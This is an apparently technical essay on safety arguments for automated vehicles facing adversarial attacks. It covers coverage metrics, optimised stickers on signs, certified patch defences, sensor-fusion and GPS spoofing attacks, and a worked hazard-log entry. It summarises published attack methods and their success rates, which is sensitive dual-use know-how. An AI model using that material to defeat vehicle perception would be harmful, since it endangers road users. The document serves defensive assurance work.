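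One such metric comes from de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database*. They sort recorded driving into categories, such as "cut-in in front of ego vehicle", and add tags for details such as a lorry nearby or a vehicle in the left lane. If N(L, C) is the number of scenarios in category C with tag L, then

coverage(n) = sum over all L and C of min(n, N(L, C)) / (n × number of tags × number of categories)

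Coverage reaches 100% when every pair of tag and category appears at least n times. Capping each count at n prevents common pairs from making up for missing ones.

De Gelder and colleagues applied the metric to more than 40,000 km of driving filmed by drones at six places on German motorways. They extracted over 200,000 scenarios and used 10 categories and 18 tags, which make 180 pairs. The rarest pair appeared 12 times, so coverage was 100% for n = 10. For n = 100, nine pairs fell short, and the coverage calculated from the published counts is 96.6%.

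A second metric measures the share of recorded time that belongs to at least one scenario. The result was about 75%, but adding a category for having no vehicle ahead would have raised it to 100%. De Gelder and colleagues point out that two categories as broad as "driving on motorway" and "driving on a non-motorway road" would also give 100% while possibly missing important information. The percentage therefore depends on the choice of categories and tags.

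### Combinations and textures

A database can cover every pair of tag and category and still lack most combinations of tags. Eighteen tags, each present or absent, allow 262,144 combinations, or about 2.6 million across ten categories. Many of these are impossible or irrelevant, but the motorway database contained only about 237,000 scenarios. Hodge and colleagues observe that an obstacle may cause a hazard only when other obstacles are in specific places. Natural traffic seldom produces such an arrangement, but an attacker can set it up. In the shadow experiments by Zhong and colleagues, the error depended on a piece of cardboard, a particular sign and the position of the sun at half past eight.

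The texture of a patch is harder to include. The drone data record where vehicles were and how they moved, so an adversarial patch on the rear doors of one of the lorries would not have changed the coverage figures. Engineers with camera recordings could add a tag for stickers on signs, perhaps with the sticker's size and position. But ten drives past ordinary stickers would satisfy that tag for n = 10, even though the danger depends on the sticker's pattern, which the tag does not record.

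Describing an attack pattern takes far more parameters than describing an ODD. A colour patch of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 colour values with 256 levels each, which gives 256³⁰⁷², or about 10⁷³⁹⁸, possible patches. An ODD description with 30 parameters and ten settings for each has 10³⁰ possible combinations.

The 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible textures are a problem for coverage only because a few of them have very different effects from the rest. Speed has infinitely many possible values, but engineers can skip nearly all of them because a car that can stop in time at 50 km/h will almost certainly do so at 50.1 km/h. Most of the textures look like coloured static and probably do little harm. In the tests by Bouzidi and colleagues, random textures raised collision rates much less than optimised ones.

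### Same description, different outcome

Suppose a car approaches the same stop sign twice, at the same speed on a dry road at noon. Both times the sign has a sticker of the same size in the same place, but one sticker shows a band's logo and the other an optimised pattern. The ODD parameters and tags all match, yet the car may stop on one approach and drive past the sign on the other. A coverage metric would count the two approaches as the same kind of scenario, so the successful stop would look like evidence about both.

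Behaviour can vary widely within a category even without an attacker. Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026), in *When and How Severely*, tested Alpamayo R1, an openly available driving model that plans a path and explains it in words. They disturbed each of 1,996 clips of real driving in eight ways, using noise, fog or a change in brightness. In 26.5% of the clips no disturbance changed the model's explanation, while in 2.5% all eight did. The planned path moved about five times as far when the explanation changed as when it stayed the same.

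They also estimated how much noise the model could tolerate in each category of scenario. For lane keeping, one of the simplest categories, the 95% confidence interval ran from a noise level of 10 to 70, the entire range they tested. Even 213 clips labelled as lane keeping were not enough to locate the limit within that range with confidence.

Burton (2022) points out in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* that machine learning failures are not equally likely for every input. If they were, the failure rate in a large enough sample would be a suitable estimate of the failure rate in operation. Because they are not, engineers also have to choose test inputs that are likely to expose failures.

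Engineers could add detail to the description until scenarios with the same description produce the same behaviour. For stickers, they would have to specify the pattern almost pixel by pixel, and tests could then cover only a tiny fraction of the possibilities. A coarse description makes full coverage achievable but groups harmless and harmful stickers together. For optimised patterns, no choice of parameters both allows full coverage and separates harmful stickers from harmless ones.

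Coverage is more useful against an attacker who copies a natural condition, such as flashing emergency lights, because results from tests with the real lights still apply. Such an attack mainly undermines the assumption that poorly covered conditions are rare.

### What the tests left uncovered

Software testers can estimate how much their tests have missed. *STADS* (2018) does this by applying methods from ecology to fuzzing. Fuzzing runs a program on large numbers of automatically generated inputs. Ecologists estimate the probability that the next animal they catch will belong to a new species. Testers can similarly estimate the probability U that the next input will reveal new behaviour in the program, and 1 − U measures how complete the testing is. In one fuzzing campaign, U was about two in 100 million after 100 hours.

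A standard estimate of U, the probability that the next scenario is of a new kind, is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the total number of scenarios recorded. If a fleet has recorded a million scenarios and 50 kinds appeared only once, the estimate is one in 20,000. This is good evidence that new kinds of scenario are rare in natural traffic, provided that future scenarios arise in the same way as past ones.

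Someone who wants a car to fail will look for the situations that testing left out, rather than drawing situations at random from traffic. The attacker can find out where the car fails without the carmaker's test plan, by trying patterns on a rented one.

This weakens the claim that Area 3 of ISO's model, the unknown hazardous scenarios, has become small. An attacker may have had the file for a working sticker for months without the engineers knowing about the scenario, and test drives are very unlikely to reveal it before somebody puts the sticker up.

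If engineers find and fix 990 of 1,000 unknown hazardous scenarios that are equally common in traffic, the natural risk from these scenarios falls by 99%. An attacker who tried scenarios at random would then need about 100 times as many attempts to find one of the remaining ten. A guided search would need fewer attempts than a random one. Once attackers find a remaining scenario, they can repeat it at will, and the people exposed to it are in as much danger as if the engineers had fixed nothing. Optimised stickers hardly ever occur in traffic, so they would not normally be among the 1,000, and the engineers' work might not reduce the number of stickers that are hazardous.

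### Attacks as a class of scenario

A carmaker could respond by adding attacks to the list of scenarios. *Leveraging Triggering Conditions for Efficient Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Vehicles* (Zhu, Philipp and Howar, 2025) already generates tests from triggering conditions such as a hidden traffic sign. The same method could produce tests with adversarial stickers in several sizes, positions and kinds of light. Engineers would find weaknesses this way, and could check after each software update that an old attack had not started to work again.

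However, a test with one patch may reveal little about how a system handles another. *Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes a patch that misled a vision-language model for infrared images in 94.33% of cases. After adversarial training, the same patch succeeded in 15.33% of cases, but a new patch optimised against the retrained model succeeded in 78.00%. A carmaker that tested only the old patch would have recorded a large improvement, most of which an attacker could undo.

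Changing the size of a patch can have a similar effect. In *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied a defence that limits unusually strong signals inside a person detector. With patches of the usual size, the protected detector had an average precision (a score that reflects both missed and false detections) of at least 53%, compared with 37% for the unprotected one. Patches that were 1.5 times as wide and optimised against the defence eliminated this advantage. A scenario class limited to patches of the usual size would not have covered this failure.

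Tests with known patches still have some value, because not every attacker knows which defence a car has. *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (2026) calls an attacker without this knowledge weaker but more realistic, and reports that its defence also works well against one. The tests on commercial cars by Wang and colleagues support this view, since most stickers optimised on public detectors failed to hide signs from those cars. A carmaker can use a fixed set of patches as evidence about attackers who download and print a pattern, but it needs new patches, optimised against the current software, to learn about attackers who adapt.

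### Search instead of sampling

Engineers can also search for the worst scenarios instead of sampling at random. The search uses the results of earlier tests to choose the next one, much as an attacker would. Hodge and colleagues note that random sampling does not target rare cases at the edge of the ODD. They built a system in which language models on a laptop propose scenarios, run them in a simulator and refine those that cause problems. They report that it finds more hazards than baseline methods.

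A search that finds no failure is much harder to interpret than one that finds a failure, which anyone can confirm by repeating the test.

| | 10,000 random stickers | 10,000 steps of optimisation |
|---|---|---|
| If the car fails | The weakness exists | The weakness exists |
| If the car never fails | With 95% confidence, fewer than about 3 in 10,000 such stickers cause a failure | This search, with this many steps, found no failure |

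The figure for random stickers assumes that each is drawn independently. In an optimisation, each sticker depends on the earlier ones, so the same calculation is invalid. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) calls this an adaptive bias and recommends developing corrections for it, as ecologists have done for some surveys. Even a corrected estimate would apply only to the search the engineers ran, and an attacker may use a better search.

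Defences against adversarial examples have often failed once someone found a better way to search for attacks. Researchers usually tested a new defence by attacking it themselves and published it when their attacks failed. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) summarises studies in which others attacked such defences. In one early study, the attacks evaded all ten detection methods examined. In another, they circumvented seven of nine defences that a leading machine learning conference had accepted in 2018. In a third, they broke all thirteen defences tested, which dated from 2018 to 2020.

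The seven defenses from the 2018 conference all obscured the gradients, which measure how small changes to an image affect the model's output and which an attacker normally uses to guide the search for errors. The errors were still there, but the usual search could no longer find them. Attackers who worked around the obstruction did find them, and a carmaker's own search could miss errors for the same reason.

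Defences against physical attacks have a similar record. Zhang and colleagues printed one pattern on a shirt and trousers and filmed two people wearing them as they turned in a circle. Without a defence, the detector missed the person in 96.06% of images. With each of nine published defences, it still missed the person in more than 64.84%. The researchers had optimised the pattern against several of the defended detectors, so they knew those defences in advance.

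*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) counts more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later work showed to be ineffective. It also found 1,652 papers that might concern defences, so these failures are a small part of the literature, and attackers may have preferred easy targets. But a preference for easy targets does not easily explain why seven of nine defences from one conference failed. Adversarial training is an exception. According to *Laundering AI Authority*, it still works under adaptive attack, but it does not protect against other kinds of attack and it reduces the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs.

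Better searches for attacks are also becoming easier to run. Carlini and colleagues gave AI agents the papers and code for 51 implementations of defences and asked them to produce working attacks. In March 2025, the best agent broke 21% of them. Language models have improved so much since then that current ones would probably break many more. A carmaker can use the same models to attack its own cars, but it has to repeat the work as the models improve, because an unsuccessful search from two years ago is now weak evidence that the cars resist attack.

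### A guarantee for every patch up to a given size

Certified defences avoid this problem because their guarantee is a mathematical proof that holds for every patch within stated limits, including patches nobody has thought of. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) describes a well-known method that covers parts of the image with blank squares, called masks, and works with any image classifier.

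Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, applied it to German traffic signs. In their smaller version, the image is 32 by 32 pixels and the attacker controls one square of 5 by 5 pixels, anywhere in the image. The defence has 36 masks of 9 by 9 pixels, spaced five pixels apart. Wherever the patch is, at least one mask covers it completely. The defence then works in three steps:

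1. The classifier labels 36 copies of the image, each with a different mask. If all the labels agree, the defence returns that label.
2. If they disagree, the defence takes each copy whose label differs from the majority and adds every mask to it in turn as a second mask. If the label never changes, the defence returns it.
3. If no copy passes this test, the defence returns the majority label.

To certify an image, engineers test the classifier on the clean version with every combination of one or two masks from a set of 36, which gives 36 × 37 / 2 = 666 combinations. If the classifier labels all of them correctly, no patch of the permitted size can change the defence's output.

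The proof starts from a mask that covers the patch completely. The masked image is then identical to the clean image with the same mask, so the classifier labels it correctly. If all 36 labels agree, they are therefore correct. If they disagree, any copy with a wrong label fails the test in the second step. One of the second masks covers the patch, leaving a clean image with two masks, and the label changes to the correct one, so the defence never returns a wrong label in this step. If the correct label is in the minority, the copy whose mask covers the patch passes the test, because its label stays correct under every second mask. If the correct label is in the majority, no copy passes, and the defence returns the majority label in the third step.

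The guarantee covers all of the roughly 10¹⁸⁰ patterns that a 5 by 5 colour patch can have, more than any amount of sampling or searching could cover.

### Certified accuracy and its cost

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that pass the check. Hardly any pass with an ordinary sign classifier, because one mask can hide the digit in the middle of the sign that distinguishes a limit of 30 from one of 80. Saxena and colleagues tested two ordinary classifiers, and none of the 651 speed limit signs passed with the smaller one. They therefore trained the classifiers on masked signs, choosing masks near the centre more often. The table gives their results for the larger classifier, with a patch that covers 2.4% of the image.

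| Training | Clean signs correct, no defence | Clean signs correct, with defence | Certified | Patched signs correct, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.2% | 96.1% | 4.8% | 74.6% |
| With masks | 97.9% | 93.7% | 60.0% | 85.7% |

The 60% is a lower limit, because an attacker may or may not be able to find a patch that works on the other 40% of signs. The 85.7% comes from patches optimised against the undefended classifier, so an attacker who took the defence into account might reduce it, but not below 60% on these images.

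The defence causes more mistakes even without an attacker. The ordinary classifier misread 0.8% of signs, while the protected one misread 6.3%. A SOTIF engineer would have to count those additional errors as natural failures. The defence also requires more computation. At 30 frames a second, a single sign would need at least 1,080 classifications a second, and up to about 20,000 if the labels disagree. *PatchCURE* (2023) treats certified robustness, ordinary accuracy and speed as a trade-off that designers can adjust.

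Results for general photographs are better. On ImageNet, with a patch covering 2% of the image, Xiang and colleagues certified 62.1% of images. *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports 75.5% with a single round of masks, which takes much less computing. However, its four theorems concern whether enough masks cover the patch, not whether the final vote among the masked images always produces the correct label, so the proof behind the 75.5% is less complete than the one behind the 62.1%.

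Certification also doesn't remove the need for coverage. Saxena and colleagues used 2,000 test images, and a carmaker would have to argue that these represent the signs its cars will encounter. Even if they do, an attacker can target a sign without a certificate, and would have many to choose from if 40% of the signs in a city had none.

### What the certificates leave out

A certificate normally applies to a clean test image whose correct label the engineers know. On the road, the correct label is unknown and the image may not be clean. Xiang and colleagues write that they do not aim to guarantee individual images in the wild. In *MRCert*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) prove that earlier masking methods can never certify an image that already contains a successful patch. Their own method can, but it certified only 35.1% of such ImageNet images when the patch was 16 pixels wide.

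The guarantee covers only patches up to a fixed size. In the traffic sign study, that size corresponds to a sticker about 12 centimetres square on a sign 75 centimetres wide, if the sign fills the image. The guarantee also does not cover two stickers unless the defence checks up to four masks at once. With 36 masks, that would raise the number of combinations from 666 to 66,711.

Some methods guarantee only that they will raise an alarm when a patch is present, which is easier than recovering the correct label. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) certifies this guarantee for 70.1% of ImageNet images with one model and 73.6% with another, for a patch covering 2% of the image. An attacker can still set off the alarm deliberately, and a car with no driver to take over might have to stop each time.

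These methods also assume that the image shows one thing to label, whereas a car first has to find the signs and pedestrians in a wide view. *ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) presents a certified defence for this task. It divides the image along many different lines, blanks out one side at a time, and runs the detector on what remains. An earlier method certified only about 10% of the objects in one common dataset and 30% in another, even when the patch was small and far from the object. ObjectSeeker improved on it by roughly 10 to 40 percentage points, but it counts an object as detected even if the reported box covers only part of it.

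ObjectSeeker protects only against patches that hide objects, a kind of attack that mostly failed on commercial cars. It does not protect against posters that imitate signs, which nearly always worked.

Xiang and colleagues also state that no defense can be certified against an unknown or unlimited attack, since every proof needs a description of what the attacker can do. A shadow across a whole sign is too large for the masks to cover, and a flashing light can affect the entire image. Proofs about patches in camera images do not apply to a lidar that someone is jamming from the roadside.

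## What a safety argument can claim instead

Even if a carmaker cannot predict how many adversarial stickers its cars will encounter on signs, it can measure how the cars respond to them. If the stickers rarely lead to harm, their number matters much less.

Safety arguments often rely on perception failures being rare. In the model in *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025), the driving software fails more often after a perception failure, but this has little effect on overall safety because it "is mitigated by the small probability of perception failures". This reasoning is sound for failures that happen by chance. If someone has put up an adversarial sticker that works, the perception failure is nearly certain, and safety depends on how the rest of the car responds.

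### Splitting the claim

A conventional safety claim gives a single number, such as at most one severe injury from running stop signs per 100 million hours of driving. To account for attacks, a carmaker can replace this claim with three statements, each supported by different evidence.

The frequency claim covers natural conditions such as glare and dirt, and the carmaker supports it with traffic data and test drives as before.

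A conditional claim covers a named class of attack. For example, one such claim could be that if someone puts a printed sticker on a stop sign, the expected harm before the sticker stops having an effect is at most h. The evidence comes from tests with the attack in place.

The rate assumption is the number of such attacks per year that the carmaker's safety argument relies on. The carmaker can't prove this number, so it has to state the number openly, along with an observation that would show it to be wrong and what the company would do in that case.

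Together they give

expected harm per year ≤ N + a × h

where N is the harm from natural conditions and a is the number of attacks a year. Each further class of attack adds its own a × h. If the carmaker sets aside a budget B for harm from attacks, the assumption only has to be that a is at most B / h. Cutting h to a tenth lets the carmaker tolerate ten times as many attacks. A carmaker that plans for a set of possible attack rates, as Brown and Cox propose, can check whether the highest of them stays below the limit.

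### A hazard-log entry for an unrecognised stop sign

Engineers keep a hazard log, which lists each hazard with its causes, the measures against it and the evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable. The entry below uses the illustrative fleet of 10,000 cars and the busy junction that cars from the fleet pass 200 times a day. One in every 200 times a car runs the stop sign at that junction, it causes severe harm.

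Suppose each car carries a map of stop signs and stops where the map shows one, even if the camera detects nothing. The car also reports the mismatch. Once cars have reported a sign three times since its last inspection, the operator has one hour to route its cars away from the junction.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazardous behaviour | The car drives through a stop sign that its camera has not recognised |
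| Possible harm | Injury in a collision with crossing traffic |
| Natural triggering conditions | Glare, dirt, branches, graffiti |
| Frequency claim | At most one run stop sign in 10,000 hours, which means 0.365 severe harms a year for the fleet |
| Evidence for it | 30,000 representative test hours without a run stop sign |
| Induced triggering condition | A printed sticker that hides a mapped stop sign |
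| Assumed attacker | Someone who can rent the car and try out stickers, but cannot alter its software, its map or its position signal |
| Conditional claim | At most 0.0028 severe harms per sticker, even at the busiest junction |
| Evidence for it | Test drives past fully covered signs, and timed drills of the operator's response |
| Rate assumption | At most 12 such stickers a year |
| Withdrawal signal | Four confirmed stickers within three months, or more than 5% of reporting cars failing to stop |
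| Response to the signal | The cars approach every mapped stop sign at reduced speed until analysts have revised the entry |
| Not covered | Signs missing from the map, false position signals, posters that imitate signs |

The figure of 0.0028 is for a sticker that hides the sign from every car. Three cars miss the sign before the operator has three reports, and about eight more miss it during the following hour. The map stops 95% of these roughly 11 cars, so the expected number that run the sign is 0.57, and one in 200 of those causes severe harm. A weaker sticker takes longer to produce three reports, but still only three cars miss the sign in that time and fewer miss it in the following hour, so 0.0028 is an upper bound for any success rate.

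The test with covered signs also removes the need to search for the worst pattern, because no sticker can hide a sign more completely than a cover. Engineers would still have to check that a pattern cannot cause a different failure, such as making the camera report a different sign that overrides the map.

The next table shows how much each measure contributes when a sticker always hides the sign. The budget for attacks is a tenth of the natural harm, or 0.0365 severe harms a year.

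| Measures | Severe harms per sticker | Stickers a year within the budget |
|---|---|---|
| None; the operator reacts to the first collision | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Map only; the operator reacts to the first collision | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Reports only, response within an hour | 0.057 | 0.6 |
| Map and reports, response within a day | 0.051 | 0.7 |
| Map and reports, response within an hour | 0.0028 | 12.9 |

If the sticker stays up until the first collision, the map alone doesn't change the harm per sticker. It only delays that collision, from about two and a half hours to two days. Combined with quick reporting, the map reduces the harm by a factor of 35.

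The 95% figure has to hold at every junction, not just on average. If the map fails because it lacks one sign in 20, an attacker can choose one of the missing signs, where the car has no backup and sends no reports. Each sticker there would cause 0.1 severe harms, and one such sticker every three years would use up nearly the whole budget. New signs need a separate entry, perhaps with a lower speed at junctions that the carmaker has not checked recently.

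The withdrawal signal will sometimes be wrong. If stickers appear independently at a rate of 12 a year, the assumption is true, but four or more will still appear in about 35% of quarters. At 48 a year, four or more will appear in 99.8% of quarters. An organised campaign would produce a cluster of stickers and trigger the signal sooner.

### How a joint analysis rates a sticker

Safety and security analysts both have to contribute to such an entry. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, April 2026) presents a procedure for running the safety and security analyses side by side for a camera-based perception module.

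| Step | HARA (safety) | TARA (security) |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Define the item | The perception module | The same module |
| 2. Analyse its functions | Ways in which the module could malfunction | Assets to protect, and a security goal for each |
| 3. Identify dangers | Hazards | Threat scenarios |
| 4–5. Assess and classify | Severity, exposure and controllability, which determine an integrity level | Impact and feasibility, which determine a risk level |
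| 6. Mitigate | Safety goals | Decisions on how to treat each risk |

They applied these steps to five weaknesses of neural networks, including poor robustness. In one of their threat scenarios, a sticker on a vehicle makes the network report an empty road. In the TARA, they rated the impact as high because the attack could cause a crash, and the feasibility as medium because the attacker has to get close to the vehicle. The resulting risk was high, and they recommended adversarial training and better robustness to physical attacks.

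The hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA) does not list the sticker separately. It falls under misclassification caused by crafted adversarial inputs, which Pavlitska and colleagues put in the worst controllability class, C3, because a car at Level 4 or above has no driver to fall back on. The corresponding safety goal is to ensure robustness against adversarial manipulation of sensor inputs or the environment. This goal sets no limit on the attacker, so no test could show that a car meets it. A conditional claim needs that limit and a figure for the harm. The ratings "high" and "C3" do not provide that figure.

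Pavlitska and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings are their own subjective judgements, made without incident data or a panel of experts. For example, they rate slipping manipulated images into the training data as more feasible than the sticker attack. Other analysts could reasonably reverse that order, because many attackers would find it easier to reach the back of a parked van than a carmaker's dataset. The procedure helps ensure that both teams consider the sticker, but its ratings can't replace measurements of what the car does.

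### Maps, memory and speed

A map check works for any pattern, but only if the car knows where it is. Cars usually combine satellite positioning with other sensors to prevent false satellite signals from misleading them. An attack called FusionRipper targets this kind of system by sending false GPS signals and waiting for moments when GPS dominates the position estimate. In tests on six recordings of real sensor data, it succeeded in at least 97% of attempts to make a car leave the road and 91.3% of attempts to put it on the wrong side. An attacker who combined it with a sticker might defeat both the camera and the map check, so the entry excludes false position signals.

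Maps help less against posters that imitate signs, because a car that ignored every unmapped stop sign would also ignore a new one. The car could instead report an unmapped sign and brake gently for it, which would give drivers behind more time to react. Sign memory, which some commercial cars already have, makes signs harder to hide but also makes false detections last longer.

Lower speed reduces harm in several ways. A camera that takes 20 frames a second has 72 chances to detect a sign over the last 20 metres at 20 km/h, but only 36 at 40 km/h. Halving the speed also cuts the braking distance to about a quarter. An attacker can't undo these effects by finding a better pattern. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes BMW's first Level 3 system, which works only in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. However, limiting a car's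 speed does not slow the traffic crossing its path.

### Sensors that fail together

Sensor fusion is the usual answer to attacks on a single sensor. Werling and colleagues illustrate its value with a car that brakes for a pedestrian if at least two of its three sensors detect one. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss the pedestrian zero, one and two times. Allowing for the limited data, the estimated failure probabilities are p₁ = 1/1002, p₂ = 2/1002 and p₃ = 3/1002. If the failures are independent, the car fails to brake with probability

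p = p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃

which is about 1.1 in 100,000. Testing the combined system directly would take about 100,000 encounters without a failure, so the assumption of independence reduces the required data by a factor of 100.

The same formula shows what happens under attack, if an attacked sensor always fails.

| Sensors under attack | Chance that the car fails to brake |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0011% |
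| One | 0.3% to 0.5%, depending on the sensor |
| Two or three | 100% |

An attack on one sensor makes failure several hundred times more likely, but the car still brakes in at least 99.5% of cases. That would be a strong conditional claim for lidar jamming, but the vote offers no protection against an attacker who can disable two sensors.

Werling and colleagues warn that sensors can also share natural weaknesses. For example, radar and lidar software can both have trouble distinguishing a stationary object from the background. The team therefore models such dependencies using field data and test-track experiments, but an attacker may create a dependency that appears in neither.

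In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) used a single object to make a camera detector and a LiDAR detector fail together. An object's shape affects both its image in a camera and where laser pulses return from, so they searched for shapes that would make both detectors fail. They altered a traffic cone, a bench and a toy car, moving points on the surface by a little over three centimetres on average. The altered cone looked slightly worn.

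They inserted each object digitally into 100 recorded scenes, seven metres ahead of the car. Depending on the object and the software, the camera and lidar models both missed it in 91% to 100% of the scenes. Random changes to the cone's shape, similar in size, worked in only 8%. When both models miss an object, no rule for combining their outputs can recover it. In a simulator, a car running Baidu's Apollo software hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and never hit a normal one.

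The physical evidence is more limited. Cao and colleagues printed the cone at less than a sixth of its full size and placed it on a model road in front of a real camera and lidar. Both detectors missed it at 18 of 20 positions but detected an ordinary cone at 19. A lidar mounted on a real vehicle also missed a full-size printed cube in 107 of 108 frames, but the team lost access to the vehicle before it could test the camera the same way.

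*Malicious Attacks against Multi-Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Driving* (Zhu, Miao and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to radar. The attack uses a piece of cardboard with a coloured pattern and metal foil. The pattern misleads the camera, the board changes the points that the lidar records, and the tilted foil reflects radar waves away from the receiver. On a real test vehicle, two small objects of this kind hid another vehicle from a system that combined all three sensors.

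Attackers can also make different sensors detect the same nonexistent object. According to *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (2021), fusion can filter out simple lidar spoofing, because the camera image does not match the false points, but not an attack that keeps the two consistent. Khan and Hasan (2026), in *Cross-Modal Phantom*, added matching false data for both sensors to 400 recorded scenes, and the perception software accepted the false object in 85.5% of them.

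That figure is weak evidence of how often the attack would work on a road. Khan and Hasan took the false cars and pedestrians from recordings of real ones, so they mainly measured how reliably the software detects objects in realistic data. To produce the same data physically, an attacker would need an infrared projector, a lidar spoofer, a clear view of the car and an estimate of how its sensors line up. Both signals would have to arrive within the same processing cycle, roughly a tenth of a second, while the car was moving.

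Some fusion systems fail even when the attacker reaches only one sensor. *Fusion is Not Enough* (2023) describes attacks on camera-lidar models through the camera alone. The calculation for two out of three sensors does not apply to systems that merge sensor data inside one neural network, because they have no separate voting step in which lidar data could override camera data.

Evidence about coordinated attacks is still scarce. In *SoK*, Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026) reviewed 48 studies of attacks on perception and found that only a few targeted sensor fusion. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) covers eight attacks on the camera and three on the radar, but only one sensor at a time. A carmaker could not use these results to claim anything about an object like the foil-covered cardboard.

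Sensor fusion also does little to reduce the hazard in the log entry. A stop sign conveys its meaning mostly through its colour and lettering, which radar does not detect and lidar detects poorly, so the useful second source for signs is the map.

### Detectors that change from frame to frame

An attacker normally optimises a sticker against a fixed model. *AdROD* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) keeps changing the model. A small additional network uses random numbers to generate variants of an ordinary object detector, each of which shuffles the image's pixels within small blocks in a different way. A sticker that fools one variant is less likely to fool the others.

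The defence has two versions. AdROD-I runs ten variants on every frame. If they disagree strongly about an object, the software treats this as a sign of an attack and keeps the weak detection. AdROD-II runs the ordinary detector and checks whether each object's path is plausible. Real objects usually shrink or disappear gradually behind something, so if a tracked sign vanishes abruptly and stays missing for three frames, the software starts running the variants.

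Wu and colleagues tested a printed sticker on a stop sign, first on a private road and then on recordings from another organisation's vehicle travelling at 20 km/h. The table gives the share of frames in which the attack succeeded, meaning the software missed, misread or badly misplaced the sign.

| Test | No defence | AdROD-I | AdROD-II |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private road | 46% to 100% within 12 m of the sign | 2.5% on average | 5.8% on average |
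| Other vehicle, high-resolution sticker | 75.9% | 31.0% | 34.5% |
| Other vehicle, low-resolution sticker | 71.9% | 21.9% | 34.4% |

The defence was much less effective on the other vehicle, whose wide-angle camera made the sign look smaller. A car that misses the sign in a third of the frames can still stop if the detections come early enough.

Wu and colleagues tested stopping in a simulator. The car began to brake after detecting the sign in three frames within a short period, at least two of them consecutive. Without a sticker, it always stopped before the line at speeds from 20 to 40 km/h. With a sticker, the undefended car missed more stops as its speed rose. With AdROD-I, the car missed no stops at any of these speeds. With AdROD-II, it occasionally missed one, but only at 40 km/h, where the sign appeared in too few frames for the software to always start tracking it.

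Both versions also left the car much more room before the stop line than it had without a defence. AdROD-II left slightly more than AdROD-I at 20 to 35 km/h, but AdROD-I left more at 40 km/h because it could react before the sign disappeared.

These stopping tests are better evidence for a conditional claim than detection rates are, because they measure the behaviour of the whole car. However, they cover only one kind of sticker in one simulated situation. Wu and colleagues also tested attackers who knew everything about the defence except the random numbers, and the attacks' success rate per image rose only from 19.5% to at most 25.7%. They designed those attacks themselves, so outsiders may find stronger ones. AdROD also does not address fake signs.

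Wu and colleagues trained one detector on stop signs with adversarial patches and compared it with AdROD-I on several kinds of object. The robustly trained detector did about as well as AdROD-I against the attack used in its training, but worse against other attacks.

| Attack, added digitally | No defence | Trained on patched stop signs | AdROD-I |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch on a stop sign | 72.8% | 19.0% | 19.5% |
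| Rectangular patch on a person | 68.5% | 67.6% | 17.2% |
| Wide patch by a traffic light | 72.9% | 48.3% | 20.2% |
| Patch in a fixed position on a car | 91.3% | 61.4% | 24.7% |

A carmaker that used this training could make a conditional claim about stickers on stop signs, but could not extend that claim to patches on people, where the training had almost no effect.

### Raising an alarm

Another approach is to detect an attack while it is under way. In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) presented a detector that compares overlapping images from three cameras, and each frame with the one before. They trained it on three simulated attacks: sound waves that blur the image by disturbing the camera's stabiliser, electromagnetic interference that adds coloured stripes, and small pixel changes that produce ghost objects. On a different simulated route, it classified all 4,450 test examples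 correctly, including 1,780 without an attack.

The test used the same three attacks as the training, and the attacker did not know about the detector. Two general-purpose anomaly detectors in the same comparison recognised none of the ghost-object images, so the perfect score may depend on training on examples of each attack.

The false alarm rate is also uncertain. If the examples are independent, zero false alarms in 1,780 means, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below about 0.17%. At 20 frames a second, a rate just under that limit would produce a false alarm about every 30 seconds. A car that stopped each time would be undriveable, so a carmaker would need a far larger test before letting the alarm control the brakes.

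An alarm reduces harm only if the car can then respond safely. Sahu and colleagues suggest a safe halt or a backup controller but leave this to future work. They did compare two driving agents, Transfuser and Interfuser, on a 1,130-metre route. Only Interfuser has a safety controller that restricts its actions. They scored each agent from 0 to 100, combining the distance completed with penalties for collisions and other violations.

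| Attack on every frame | Transfuser | Interfuser |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 74.2 |
| Blur | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| Ghost objects, stronger version | 5.4 | 50 |
| Coloured stripes, severe | 0.3 | 60 |

Sahu and colleagues attribute Interfuser's smaller losses to its safety controller. But Interfuser was so cautious that, even without an attack, it drove slowly, stopped unnecessarily and ran out of time after 74% of the route. Chance also affected the scores, since Interfuser scored 100 under some other attacks, more than it did without any. The blur attack gives the clearest result because it nearly stopped both agents from driving acceptably, even though it left their other sensors untouched.

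### How strong an attacker to assume

A critic could object that a conditional claim cannot be achieved against a strong attacker. Someone who can disable every sensor and falsify the car's position will defeat any combination of the measures above, and even certified patch defences only guarantee protection against patches up to a stated size.

The carmaker therefore has to limit the means it assumes an attacker has, and defend that limit with evidence. In the log entry, the attacker can rent a car and test stickers but cannot change the car's software. To support this limit, the carmaker could report what published attacks required, what the equipment costs, and how well the car's software and maps are protected. It could also give an independent team the same means and see what they achieve.

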